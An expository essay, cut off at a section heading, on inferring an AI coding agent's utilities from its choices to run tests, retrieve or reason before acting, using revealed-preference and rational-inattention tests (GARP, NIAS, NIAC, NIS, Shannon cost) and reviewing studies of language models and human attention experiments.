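# What an AI model's choices to inspect, query or reason before acting reveal about its utilities

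## What a decision to inspect could reveal

Revealed preference is a method in economics for inferring what an agent values from what it chooses. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 for consumers buying goods. In the past decade or so, economists have extended it to choices about learning, such as whether to look something up, ask a question or run a check before acting, and how hard to think. If an agent gives something up to learn a fact before it acts, that is some evidence that the fact matters to it. AI systems built on language models make such choices all the time, and researchers have begun to apply the same tests to them.

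A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop. Suppose one is working on a reported bug and has narrowed the cause to the parser or the cache, each with its own fix. It can commit one of the fixes now or run a test first. The *state* is the fact that is unknown when the agent acts and that determines which action is right. In this example, it is the bug's location. The agent's *prior* is the probabilities it gives to the states before it learns anything, and its *posterior* is the probabilities it gives them afterwards. A *signal* is any source of information, described by how likely each reading is in each state; economists also call it an experiment. An *inspection* is any step the agent takes to learn before acting, whether reasoning, retrieval, a question or a tool call such as running the test. The *stakes* are the difference in utility between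 acting rightly and acting wrongly. The *information cost* is the utility the analyst assumes the agent gives up to obtain the signal.

Real agents differ widely in how often they test. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 public records of agents repairing bugs from real software projects and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. One pairing of agent program and model averaged 2.0, and another averaged 18.7. They then barred agents from running tests. For two commercial agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the success rate fell by 1.25 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. In one comparison, Claude Code solved 63% of tasks under the ban and 64% without it, and the ban cut its use of tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, by 56%. Without some account of what a test is worth, we can't safely conclude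 either that these agents test heavily because they care a great deal about being right or that the testing is wasteful.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the agent gives probability p to the likelier state, with p at least one half. Set the utility of committing the wrong fix at 0 and that of the right fix at S, the same in both states, so that S is the stakes. Acting at once on the likelier state yields pS on average. Now add a test that points to the true state with probability q, whichever state that is, where q is also at least one half. The agent can follow the test, which yields qS, or disregard it, which still yields pS. The *value of information* is the rise in expected utility from acting after a signal rather than without it, so here

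V = S × (q − p) when q is greater than p, and V = 0 otherwise.

With a prior of 0.7 on the parser and stakes of 10, the agent expects 7 if it acts at once. A perfect test raises that to 10, so it is worth 3. A test that is right 80% of the time raises it to 8, so it is worth 1. All of that value comes from the cases where the test makes the agent switch fixes. If the reading points to the cache, the parser's probability falls to about 0.37 by Bayes' rule, and the agent switches. If it points to the parser, the probability rises to about 0.90, and the agent commits the fix it would have committed without the test.

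If the prior is instead 0.85, a reading that points to the cache still leaves the parser at about 0.59. No reading would change the action, so the 80% test is worth nothing, however large the stakes, even though it moves the agent's beliefs a good deal. An agent that skips the test may therefore still care about the outcome. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) shows similarly that, for players in a game, a signal less precise than the prior evidence has no value. An exercise in the lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) has a sharper version. At even odds, a second independent run of the same noisy test adds nothing to the first, because a conflicting reading only brings the agent back to even odds.

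An agent that maximises utility net of cost inspects when the value of the information, V, exceeds its cost. Economists use this rule to infer utilities from choices. If an agent with a prior of 0.7 buys a perfect test at a cost of 2, then 0.3 × S is at least 2, so the stakes, S, are at least 6.7. If it declines the same test at a cost of 4, the stakes are at most 13.3. These bounds depend on the prior. If the prior were 0.9, the same two choices would put the stakes between 20 and 40.

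What we can infer from a decision to inspect also depends on how inspecting lowers the agent's payoff. The standard theory subtracts a penalty from the utility of the outcome. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) instead models an agent's choice to test or commit with a discount, where each inspection multiplies the final reward by a factor γ below one. When the inspection is a document search, the paper's rule is to retrieve whenever γ times the chance of a right answer after retrieval is at least the chance of a right answer without it. The size of the reward doesn't affect this comparison, so doubling it would leave every retrieval choice unchanged. No number of these choices would therefore show how much such an agent valued a right answer.

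Seen this way, the repair results of Lin and colleagues look less puzzling. Between 81% and 100% of the commercial agents' failed repairs had passed the agent's own tests before failing the official ones. A test that passes whether or not the fix is right has no value, however high the stakes. The figure makes the tests look slightly less useful than they are, because it leaves out repairs that succeeded because a test caught a fault the agent then fixed. The comparison with agents barred from testing does not have this problem. The user pays for the tokens these tests use and has to wait for them to run, but nothing in the records shows that either the expense or the delay lowers whatever the agent's behaviour maximises.

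### From choices to a utility

Revealed preference analysis first tests whether any utility could have produced the observed choices and, if one could, uses the choices to bound it. In the classical case, the data are purchases at varying prices. Suppose a shopper buys basket X when basket Y costs no more, and on another day buys Y when X costs strictly less. No utility that rises with the amount of goods fits both days. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) forbids such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. The survey *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024) sets out Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility rationalises it, meaning that the utility makes every purchase optimal. A linear program can check whether such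 a utility exists.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, applied this test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model several generations old. They gave it 25 budgets, each of 100 points to divide between two goods at different prices, in four settings: risky assets, money now or in a month, money for oneself or a stranger, and meat or tomatoes. They ran each setting 100 times, and between 81 and 95 of those runs contained no violation, depending on the setting. On an index where 1 means no budget needs shrinking to remove contradictions, the model averaged 0.997 to 0.999, against 0.963 to 0.985 for people in a parallel experiment. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers failed it.

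The researchers then reworded the prompt to give the price of one unit in points instead of the number of units that one point buys. The budgets were identical, yet the average index fell to about 0.9 in three settings and to 0.698 in the one about sharing with a stranger. A utility over goods cannot explain this drop, because the goods and prices stayed the same. The index also fell for people under the new wording, but by less.

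Studies of newer models continue to find this split. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), which studies choices among investment portfolios, reports a clear distinction between coherence about economic content and invariance to economically irrelevant features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that such tests since 2023 have found rationality in some narrow domains and fragility in others, with results that depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain.

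The economist Isaiah Andrews makes the most general case for these tests in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). He starts from theorems like Afriat's, in which an axiom is both necessary and sufficient for choices to count as rational. If a model's answers satisfy the axiom, no other test of those answers could show that they violate this standard of rationality. The test also needs no labels or human raters, because an evaluator can generate thousands of budget problems and check the model's answers against one another. Andrews proposes using the size of the violations both as a score and as a training penalty.

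He also says that coherence does not restrict which objective a model pursues, and that a model could satisfy every axiom with terrible beliefs and a terrible utility. Nor do the data single out one utility, since many will fit the same finite set of choices. This seems right, and it means that passing the test justifies searching for a model's utility, but we can't infer the model's aims from its consistency alone.

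### Not caring and not knowing

Budget experiments state every price and quantity in the prompt. In most decisions the chooser isn't given all of this information, so ordinary choice data don't separate what the chooser prefers from what the chooser noticed. The economists Henry Block and Jacob Marschak pointed out in 1960 that a man who sometimes picks one object and sometimes another may find them almost equally desirable, or may have trouble perceiving how they differ. They called the two causes desirability and perceptibility. *Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) builds a review of the economics of attention on their remark. Choosing an orange over an apple is evidence of a preference for the orange only if the chooser noticed the apple, and the choice alone does not show whether they did.

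The coding agent's behavior is ambiguous in the same way. If it commits the parser fix when the bug was in the cache, it may have cared little about the outcome, or it may have been unable to tell where the bug was. Data on inspection help because learning takes effort, and the amount the agent chooses to do should change with the stakes. If it makes fewer errors on equally difficult tasks when the stakes are higher, then some of its earlier ignorance was a choice. If it doesn't, it may be indifferent to the outcome or unable to do better.

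*State-dependent choice data* record how often the agent takes each action in each true state. They suit cases where the learning can't be observed, as when a model reasons internally before it answers. Suppose the bug is in the parser in 70% of tasks, and the agent commits the parser fix in 90% of those and in 30% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the bug is in the parser is 0.875 when the agent commits the parser fix and 0.25 when it commits the other. From these probabilities, the analyst can infer something about what the agent knew without watching it learn. The idea comes from psychophysics, where Ernst Weber was placing unequal weights in people's hands and recording their mistakes in the 1830s. Two conditions, No Improving Action Switches (NIAS) and No Improving Attention Cycles (NIAC), test whether such data are consistent with costly learning, much as GARP tests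 whether choices from budgets are consistent with maximizing a utility function. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) formally relates the two theories. This approach lacks the convenience Andrews prizes of working without labels, because somebody has to know the true state in every task.

The other kind of record logs the agent's visible purchases, meaning each test run, search or question, along with its price if it has one. An analyst can find the switching price by raising the price until the agent stops buying. Caplin gives two reasons to be cautious about such logs, even though they look more direct. A buyer may not absorb the information it bought, and it may also have learned things that no log records. For example, a language model can ignore a test result in its context, or settle the question in its reasoning before it calls any tool.

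To infer an agent's utilities from its decision to inspect, the analyst needs to know the agent's prior, and a model's reported confidence can be a poor guide to how often it is right. On a set of factual questions, Ding and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.618, where 0 is perfect, before a statistical correction cut it to 0.029. An agent that is wrongly sure of its answer will skip a valuable check, and an observer who assumes its beliefs are accurate will think it did not care about the outcome.

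### Three claims

Suppose an agent's logs show that, at a prior of 0.7, it always buys the perfect test at a cost of 2 and never at a cost of 4. These choices support three claims about its utilities, which differ greatly in strength.

The weakest claim is consistency, meaning that some utility (for example, one with stakes of 10) and some information cost would make the behaviour optimal. This claim is informative only if the test rules out a utility that is indifferent to everything, because that utility makes any behaviour optimal when information is free.

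Identification means that the data determine which utility the agent has. Here the data only narrow the stakes to between 6.7 and 13.3, and even that requires knowing both the prior and the cost of inspecting. If the cost is also unknown, the choices determine at most the ratio of the stakes to the cost, because doubling both would not change what the agent does.

Attribution is the claim that the utility belongs to the model, rather than to its training or its prompt. More data of the same kind will not settle this, since even a perfectly consistent and fully identified utility might come from the instructions. Ding and colleagues observe that agents' policies for exploring depend in a complex way on prompt, inputs and training data, and that they are often static. For example, SWE-agent, a coding agent, starts by reading through the existing code whatever the task. Andrews recommends giving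 the model one fixed role within each batch of questions, since it is unclear why answers given in different roles should agree. That is sensible for a test of coherence, but the result then applies only to the model in that role. In one condition of the repair experiments, Lin and colleagues gave agents a budget of one or three test runs and added "Unused budget is wasted opportunity!" to the prompt. An agent that then spent its whole budget might have done so because it valued a correct fix, or only because it was following the prompt.

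## Testing whether information was acquired rationally

Of the three claims, economists can test only consistency exactly. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) proved that state-dependent choice data satisfy two conditions, NIAS and NIAC, if and only if some information cost makes the behaviour optimal. The analyst has to know the prior and the utility of every action in every state, but not what the agent learned or the information cost. A version of the theorem also covers unknown utilities, but here the utility is known.

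The agent in the theorem updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility minus the information cost, with the same cost function in every problem. That function can otherwise take any form, including infinite cost for signals the agent cannot obtain, so the theorem covers step-by-step search, measurement with adjustable precision and a hard limit on attention. It does not cover agents that discount the final reward with each inspection, as in Ding and colleagues' model.

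Suppose the coding agent works through two batches of bug reports. In both, the bug is equally likely to be in the parser or the cache. A right fix earns 1 point in the first batch and 4 points in the second, a wrong fix earns nothing, and the agent's utility equals its points. Wherever the bug is, the agent commits the right fix 70% of the time in the first batch and 90% of the time in the second. Economists would call each batch a decision problem and ask whether any information cost could make this pair of accuracies optimal.

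### Reading beliefs from actions

Let P(a, ω) be the share of tasks in which the state is ω and the agent takes action a, and let P(a) be the share in which it takes a whatever the state. The *revealed posterior* for ω, given that the agent took a, is

P(a, ω) / P(a).

For the state that the agent's fix matches, it is 0.7 in the low-reward batch and 0.9 in the high-reward batch.

The agent's actual beliefs may have been finer than this. If half of its parser fixes followed readings that left it at 0.6, and half followed readings that left it at 0.8, the analyst would still see 0.7. The analyst can reconstruct only a *revealed signal*, which has one reading for each action. It is the agent's true signal with noise added, and it is the least informative signal that could have produced the data. The statistician David Blackwell proved that adding noise to a signal never makes it more valuable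 in any decision problem, so the revealed signal is worth at most as much as the true one. The proofs below rely on this.

The No Improving Action Switches condition (NIAS) requires each action to be the best one available at its own revealed posterior. For every action a that the agent takes, and every alternative b,

Σ P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ P(a, ω) u(b, ω),

where u is the utility and Σ sums over the states. Any optimal agent satisfies it. After each reading that led the agent to take a, action a did at least as well as b, and averaging over those readings preserves the inequality.

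Both batches pass, because a fix that is right 70% or 90% of the time is a better choice than the other fix. A failure is easier to see with unequal payoffs. In the earlier case, the parser fix had a 0.875 probability of being right when the agent committed it, and a 0.25 probability when the agent committed the cache fix. Both choices are sensible if the rewards are equal. But if a right parser fix earns 4 and a right cache fix earns 1, the agent averages 0.75 when it commits the cache fix, and committing the parser fix would have averaged 0.25 × 4 = 1. Nothing the agent might have learned could make its behaviour optimal under those payoffs.

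### Comparing what the agent learned in different problems

NIAS takes the agent's learning as given, so it places no limit on how much or how little the agent should have learned. For that, the analyst has to compare problems. Let G(i, j) be the expected utility the agent would get in problem i if it acted as well as possible on the signal it revealed in problem j:

G(i, j) = sum over a of [ the largest value, over actions b, of Σ Pⱼ(a, ω) uᵢ(b, ω) ].

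G(i, j) is the expected reward the agent would get in problem i if it treated each action from problem j as a signal about the state and chose the best response to it. When the task is to match the state, as in the two batches, G(i, j) is the reward in problem i times the accuracy in problem j.

The No Improving Attention Cycles condition (NIAC) requires that no reshuffling of signals among problems raises the total. For any list of problems 1, 2, …, n,

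G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) + … + G(n, n) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 3) + … + G(n, 1).

In the example, the agent earns 1 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.9 = 4.3 over the two batches. If it had used the better signal for the low reward and the worse one for the high reward, it would have earned 1 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.7, so the data pass the test. Now suppose the agent had been right 80% of the time at the low reward and 70% of the time at the high one. It would have earned 0.8 + 2.8 = 3.6, and swapping the signals would have given it 0.7 + 3.2 = 3.9. These data fail the test because the agent had access to the better signal but used it where it was worth less.

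Any optimal agent passes because the costs of its signals cancel. Let K₁ and K₂ be the costs of the signals it actually used at the low and high rewards. Net of cost, the agent preferred the first signal at the low reward and the second at the high reward. If we add these two inequalities, K₁ and K₂ each appear once on both sides and cancel, leaving a comparison of gross utilities. The same cancellation works around a longer cycle. The analyst sees only the revealed signals, but the comparison still holds when they replace the true ones. In the problem where it was used, a revealed signal yields exactly what the agent earned. In any other problem, it yields no more than the true signal would have, by Blackwell's theorem, so the substitution can only lower the smaller side.

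Here the problems differ only in the size of the reward, so NIAC means that accuracy must not fall as the reward rises. When problems call for different kinds of knowledge, comparing them in pairs may not be enough. Suppose the agent can learn one of three unrelated facts about each bug. The table gives the utility each fact would add in three batches of tasks, and an asterisk marks the fact the agent learns.

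| | Location | Trigger | Release that introduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 2* | 3 | 0 |
| Batch 2 | 0 | 2* | 3 |
| Batch 3 | 3 | 0 | 2* |

Swapping facts between any two batches lowers their total from 4 to 3, so every pair passes. But if the agent had learned the trigger in batch 1, the release in batch 2 and the location in batch 3, its total would have risen from 6 to 9. Passing up the trigger in batch 1 is rational only if the trigger costs at least 1 more than the location. By the same reasoning, the release must cost at least 1 more than the trigger, and the location at least 1 more than the release. No set of costs can meet all three conditions, so none can explain the agent's choices.

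These comparisons assume that the prior is the same in every problem. The theorem does not restrict how costs change with the prior, so an experimenter who varies how often each bug occurs can still test NIAS but not NIAC.

### Constructing the cost

It is less obvious that the two conditions are enough. Caplin and Dean treat this as an assignment problem in which each decision problem receives one signal. Any reassignment of signals breaks up into separate cycles, and by NIAC no cycle raises total expected utility, so the agent's assignment is the best one. In 1957 the economists Tjalling Koopmans and Martin Beckmann had shown that prices can support any best assignment, because at the right prices every recipient prefers the item it already has. Caplin and Dean use these prices as the information costs and make every signal the agent never used infinitely costly. Each revealed signal then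 gives its own problem the highest expected utility net of cost, and NIAS ensures that the agent's actions make the best use of it.

One such set of costs can be calculated directly. The signal in problem 1 is assigned a cost of zero. Each step from problem i to problem j adds G(i, j) − G(i, i), the amount the agent passed up in problem i by not using the signal from problem j. The cost of any other signal is the largest total along a chain of steps from problem 1 to that signal's problem. A largest total exists because NIAC guarantees that returning to a problem already visited never increases the total.

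The same inequalities bound how much more the 90% signal costs than the 70% signal. At the low reward, the agent used the 70% signal even though the 90% signal would have earned it 0.2 more, so the extra cost must be at least 0.2. At the high reward, it used the 90% signal, which earned it 3.6 − 2.8 = 0.8 more, so the extra cost is at most 0.8. Any value between 0.2 and 0.8 fits. For the failing data, the extra cost would have to be at least 0.4 and at most 0.1, which is impossible.

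Testing more reward levels would narrow the range. If the agent's accuracy jumps from 70% to 90% somewhere between rewards of 2 and 2.1, the extra cost lies between 0.40 and 0.42. A cost inferred this way is called a *pseudo-cost*. It is measured in units of utility and need not match any real expense, such as the price of tokens.

The reasoning closely resembles Afriat's theorem about purchases. In Afriat's setting, the analyst knows what each basket costs and looks for a utility that would explain the purchases, while here the analyst knows the reward from each signal and looks for an information cost. Both problems reduce to a finite set of inequalities, which have a solution unless the choices contradict one another around some cycle. But GARP depends only on which baskets the shopper could afford, whereas NIAC adds up amounts of utility, because the information cost is subtracted from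 the reward in the same units.

Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy turned this resemblance into a formal equivalence in *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention*. Signals correspond to baskets, and a more informative signal corresponds to a basket with more of every good. Measures of how nearly a shopper's choices satisfy GARP therefore also apply to choices about information, so an analyst can report how large an agent's violations are as well as whether it has any.

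### What the choices cannot show about the cost

Caplin and Dean prove that if any cost of information explains the data, so does one with three properties: a more informative signal never costs less, learning nothing has zero cost, and randomising between two signals costs no more than their average cost. Assuming these properties therefore does not change which data pass the test.

So no amount of such data could refute these properties, even if they were false. If the coding agent could only run its full test suite, and had to do extra work to get a vaguer answer, its choices would still fit a cost function that assigned the vaguer answer an equal or lower cost.

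A slightly stronger assumption, that the agent always gives up more utility to get more information, can be refuted. If the agent is right 90% of the time even when a right fix earns nothing, then under that assumption it is giving up utility for information it has no use for. The analyst would have to conclude that the agent gives up no extra utility to get this much information, or that the points do not represent its utility.

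Choices also reveal only differences in cost unless the analyst fixes a starting point. Suppose that learning nothing is free. In the example, a guess earns 0.5 at the low reward and the 70% signal earns 0.7, so the 70% signal costs at most 0.2, and the 90% signal costs between 0.2 and 1. For signals the agent never used, choices give only a lower bound. A perfect signal would have earned 0.4 more than the 90% signal at the high reward, so it must cost at least 0.4 more, but it might cost far more than that or be impossible to obtain.

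The analyst also cannot tell from the final choices how the learning unfolded. Caplin and Dean consider an agent that learns in stages, with a separate cost for each, and decides after every stage whether to continue. NIAS and NIAC are still the necessary and sufficient conditions. A model that reasons for fifty steps and stops when it is confident enough could therefore produce the same data as one that chooses a single signal at the outset, and the analyst would need a record of the steps to tell them apart.

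### Fixed capacity

In many models of perception, the agent has a fixed set of signals that all take the same effort, and it uses whichever suits the problem best. A higher reward may change what the agent attends to, but not how much information it can take in. For instance, an agent that could learn any one of the three facts about a bug with the same effort should learn the fact worth 3 in every batch.

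Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, show that data fit a fixed capacity exactly when they satisfy a condition called No Improving Switches (NIS). Let U(i) be the expected utility the agent actually earned in problem i. NIS requires

U(i) ≥ G(i, j) for every pair of problems i and j, including i = j.

An agent with a fixed capacity must satisfy NIS, since it could have used any signal from one problem in all the others without exceeding that capacity. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025) prove the converse in an earlier version of the paper by taking the revealed signals themselves as the fixed set. If NIS holds, each problem's own signal is the best in that set, and the agent acts on it as well as it can.

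NIS implies both of the other conditions. When i and j are the same problem, NIS requires that the agent could not have done better by changing its actions, which is NIAS. When NIAS holds, U(i) equals G(i, i), and summing the NIS inequalities around any cycle gives NIAC. The passing example shows that the reverse does not hold. The agent earned 0.7 at the low reward, where the signal it used at the high reward would have earned 0.9. An agent with a fixed capacity would have used the better signal both times. The bounds on the extra cost also rule out a fixed capacity, because equal costs would mean a difference of zero, which is outside the range from 0.2 to 0.8.

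When only the size of the reward changes, NIS requires accuracy to be the same at every reward. An agent with identical accuracies above one half satisfies all three conditions, but it may be unable to do better, be indifferent to the reward, or discount its reward for each inspection. So when a language model reads its reward in a prompt, passing all three tests is not evidence that the reward had any effect.

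### The Shannon cost

Applied work usually assumes a specific cost function. The most common one, which the economist Christopher Sims brought into economics, uses Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the entropy. For a set of probabilities p, the entropy is H = −Σ p ln p, which is zero when the agent is certain and largest when all states are equally likely. The cost of a signal is proportional to how much it reduces entropy on average:

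K = κ × (entropy of the prior − average entropy of the posteriors).

The constant κ is the cost of one unit of information, and it is the only free parameter.

With two equally likely states and a reward r for matching the state, an agent with accuracy q gets

rq − κ × [ln 2 + q ln q + (1 − q) ln(1 − q)].

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best accuracy:

ln(q / (1 − q)) = r / κ.

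The left side is the log-odds of a correct choice, so under the model log-odds rise in direct proportion to the reward. An accuracy of 0.7 at a reward of 1 means odds of 7 to 3 and a κ of about 1.18. At a reward of 4, the odds should be (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, which is an accuracy of 0.967. The agent in the example reached only 0.9, so its behaviour passes NIAC but its accuracy rose too slowly to fit the Shannon cost.

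The rejection depends on the assumption that the agent could have chosen an accuracy of 0.967. If it had only the 70% and 90% signals, any κ between about 0.7 and 2.8 would make both of its choices optimal. The test can also reject an agent over a small loss. With κ at 1.18, stopping at 0.9 lowers the agent's net utility of 3.2 by only about 0.06, and an agent that is slightly careless about finding its optimum could easily stop there.

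The Shannon cost has two other distinctive implications. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, a 2022 paper by Caplin, Dean and John Leahy, shows that the two together single out the Shannon cost from a wide class of cost functions. The first is that small changes in the prior don't change the posteriors. If the agent ends up assigning the parser a probability of 0.7 or 0.3 when the prior odds are even, it should end up at the same two beliefs when the parser's prior probability is 0.6, reaching 0.7 in three quarters of the tasks. Once the prior passes 0.7, it should stop inspecting. The second is that only payoffs matter, so how similar two states look has no effect on how hard they are to tell apart. That seems implausible for debugging, where two faults in the same function are presumably harder to distinguish than a parser bug and a network outage.

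### Experiments with people

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) ran these tests on students in New York. Each screen showed 100 balls, some red and some blue, and the number of red balls was the state. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could find the right answer. Students mostly earned probability points, each of which added one percentage point to their chance of winning a cash prize. Expected utility is proportional to the chance of winning, so the payoffs are known up to scale even when a student's attitude to money is unknown.

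One experiment tested whether people adjust what they learn to the options they have. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal probability. In one problem, participants chose between a sure 50 points and an option B that paid slightly more than 50 if there were 51 red balls and less if there were 49. In another, they also had an option C that paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. When there were 51 red balls, adding C raised the share of people choosing B from 28% to 56%.

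If people's tastes merely fluctuated at random, or if they always received the same noisy signal, adding C could only have taken choices away from B. The rise in choices of B makes sense if C gave people a reason to look carefully, since those who looked and found 51 red balls did best by choosing B. With only 28 participants, the estimate is rough, but the rise is significant at the 1% level.

The test closest to the coding example used the same two states and paid 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize for naming the correct state. Fifty-two people faced each reward 50 times. The table gives their average accuracy and the κ, in points, that each average would imply under the Shannon formula.

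| Points for a right answer | Average accuracy | Implied κ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 44 |
| 70 | 72% | 74 |
| 95 | 75% | 85 |

The averages satisfy NIAS and NIAC. Dean and Neligh found that 2% of participants significantly violated NIAS alone, 17% significantly violated NIAC alone and nobody violated both. The remaining 81% had no significant violation, and *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) repeats this figure. The count is lenient, because someone who guessed at random on every screen or counted carefully whatever the reward would usually be among the 81%. Dean and Neligh also call the setting undemanding. The rise in average accuracy is better evidence that incentives mattered, because the difference in accuracy between the lowest and highest rewards is too large to put down to chance.

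The Shannon cost predicts people's accuracy poorly. If κ were constant, someone who was right 67% of the time for a reward of 5 points would be right 99.6% of the time for 40. A group of people with different values of κ will not follow the formula even if each of them does, so Dean and Neligh also compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the Shannon model predicts in 66 of 221 comparisons, and significantly more quickly in 8. Dean also used the model to predict accuracy at 95 points from accuracy at 5, and reports that 44% of participants adjusted significantly more slowly than predicted and 19% more quickly.

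Two further experiments test the other implications of the Shannon cost. In one, 54 people faced priors that ranged from even odds to 85%. Those whose beliefs at even odds implied that they should stop looking under the new prior did so about 30% of the time, compared with at most 13% for everyone else. The Shannon model correctly predicts the direction of this difference but not its size. Choices at the 85% prior fit NIAS somewhat less well. When people bet on the unlikely state, they were right only about half the time, which is the borderline for satisfying NIAS, and 11% of them significantly violated it.

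In the other experiment, 23 people judged whether more than half the balls were red. Under the Shannon cost, their accuracy should not have depended on how close the number of red balls was to 50, but they made more mistakes near 50.

The published version, Dean and Neligh (2023), keeps both main conclusions, that people adjust their attention to incentives as the general theory predicts and that costs proportional to the reduction in Shannon entropy do not fit their behavior. The best fit is a more flexible cost that allows a slower response to incentives and makes some states harder to tell apart than others. An AI system whose choices do not fit the Shannon formula may therefore still be acquiring information rationally.

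Caplin and colleagues later used the same data to test for a fixed capacity. With four rewards, there are six ways to apply the signal from a higher reward to a lower one. All six would have raised expected utility, while none of the switches in the other direction would have. Relative to the maximum possible earnings, the largest gain comes from using the accuracy people reached at 95 points when only 5 points were at stake, which would have raised their average from 3.34 points to 3.77. The data reject NIS at the 1% level. Pooling people does not undermine this result, because if nobody's accuracy had changed with the reward, the average could not have changed either.

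NIS also failed in two other visual tasks, which were counting between 38 and 42 dots and judging whether a display held more seven-sided or nine-sided shapes. In the shapes task, average accuracy rose from 63% for 1 point to 69% for 16 points, then fell to 68% for 32 points. On its face, the drop violates NIAC, but chance could easily produce a drop that small.

The exception was a task in which 81 people judged whether an angle was 35, 40, 45, 50 or 55 degrees. Their accuracy barely changed with the reward, and the data did not reject a fixed capacity. The same people had been much more accurate at higher rewards in the dot-counting task, so indifference to the money can't explain the result. Caplin and colleagues suggest that extra effort improves counting but does little for judging angles. The comparison is a useful model for testing AI systems, because a lack of response to rewards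 in one task is much easier to interpret when the same agent responds to the same rewards in another. Caplin, Martin and Philip Marx ran the three tests on a chest X-ray classifier, which also failed NIS but passed NIAS and NIAC.

People may also be wrong about what attention costs them. Someone who acts optimally on a mistaken view of the cost will still pass NIAC, and the analyst will recover the mistaken cost. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) looked for such mistakes by asking people how much they would pay to make a task easier. Suppose the easier version raises a person's accuracy from 0.7 to 0.9. Each extra point of reward makes the easier version worth 0.2 points more, so the amount the person is willing to pay should rise by the same amount. In all the experiments it rose with the reward, but by too little, and experience and feedback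 did not necessarily remove the error. A cost inferred from how accuracy responds to rewards may therefore be a poor guide to what the same agent would pay for a better tool.

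## What can be inferred when the utility is unknown

NIAS and NIAC take the utility as given, which is reasonable in experiments with people because the experimenter sets the prizes. With an AI system, the utility is usually what the analyst wants to find. The obvious approach is to search for any utility with which the data satisfy both conditions. Whether this search can fail depends on which utilities the analyst allows. It always succeeds if each decision problem can have its own utility.

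### A utility for every dataset

If information is free, a constant utility passes the test whatever the model chooses. Requiring each chosen action to be better than the alternatives by some margin would exclude constant utilities, but the test would still rule nothing out, because a utility that varies with the action and the state can also fit any data.

To construct one, take a single decision problem and let γₐ be the revealed posterior for action a. Its squared length, |γₐ|², is the sum of the squares of its probabilities. Give action a in state ω the utility

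u(a, ω) = γₐ(ω) − ½|γₐ|².

An action is then worth more in the states that were common when the agent took it. For the information cost of a signal, use half the expected squared length of the posteriors it produces:

K = ½ × average of |p|², where p is the posterior after each reading.

A more informative signal pushes the posteriors further apart, which raises their average squared length, so more information always costs more.

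Now suppose a reading leaves the agent with posterior p, and it takes action a. Its expected utility is Σ p(ω)γₐ(ω) − ½|γₐ|². Subtracting ½|p|², which is what this reading contributes to the cost, leaves

Σ p(ω)γₐ(ω) − ½|γₐ|² − ½|p|² = −½ Σ [p(ω) − γₐ(ω)]².

The net utility is minus half the squared distance between the agent's belief and γₐ, the revealed posterior of the action a that it takes. The agent does best by taking the action with the nearest revealed posterior, and no strategy can average more than zero. With the revealed signal, the agent's belief is exactly γₐ whenever it takes a, so the distance is always zero and the observed behaviour is optimal. An action the agent never took can have a utility of zero in every state, which makes it worse than the observed behaviour at any belief.

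The same steps work for every other problem. Each problem has its own utilities but uses the same cost formula, so a single information cost rationalises the whole dataset.

The coding agent that failed NIAC shows how this works. It was right 80% of the time when a right fix earned 1 point, and 70% of the time when a right fix earned 4. The construction gives a right fix a utility of 0.8 − 0.34 = 0.46 and a wrong one 0.2 − 0.34 = −0.14 in the first batch, and 0.41 and 0.01 in the second. The table shows what the agent would get from signals of different accuracy.

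| Accuracy of signal | Information cost | Net utility, 1-point batch | Net utility, 4-point batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no inspection) | 0.25 | −0.09 | −0.04 |
| 70% | 0.29 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.34 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −0.04 | −0.09 |

Under the constructed utility, the agent's actual accuracy is the best choice in each batch. The stakes are 0.6 in the batch where a right fix earned 1 point and 0.4 in the batch where it earned 4, so this utility explains the failure by assuming the agent cares less about the batch with the higher reward. An agent that committed the wrong fix in 80% of tasks would also pass, with a utility that rewarded wrong fixes. The analyst could not tell whether it wanted to leave the bug in place or was bad at debugging.

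Knowing the information cost does not help if there is only one decision problem. Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), in *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, prove that, for any given cost, the choices that some utility makes optimal come arbitrarily close to every feasible pattern of choice. No finite record could therefore refute the cost, except by showing the agent doing something the cost makes infeasible. The utility that fits is, in effect, the slope of the cost function at the observed behaviour, and a convex function has a slope almost everywhere. In the construction above, for example, u(a, ω) describes the flat surface that touches ½|p|² at γₐ. Lipnowski and Ravid also show that the result does not depend on indifference. If more information always costs more, there are at least as many states as actions, and the agent has enough flexibility in what it can learn, the analyst can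 almost always choose a utility whose only optimum is as close as desired to the observed behaviour.

### What gives the test content again

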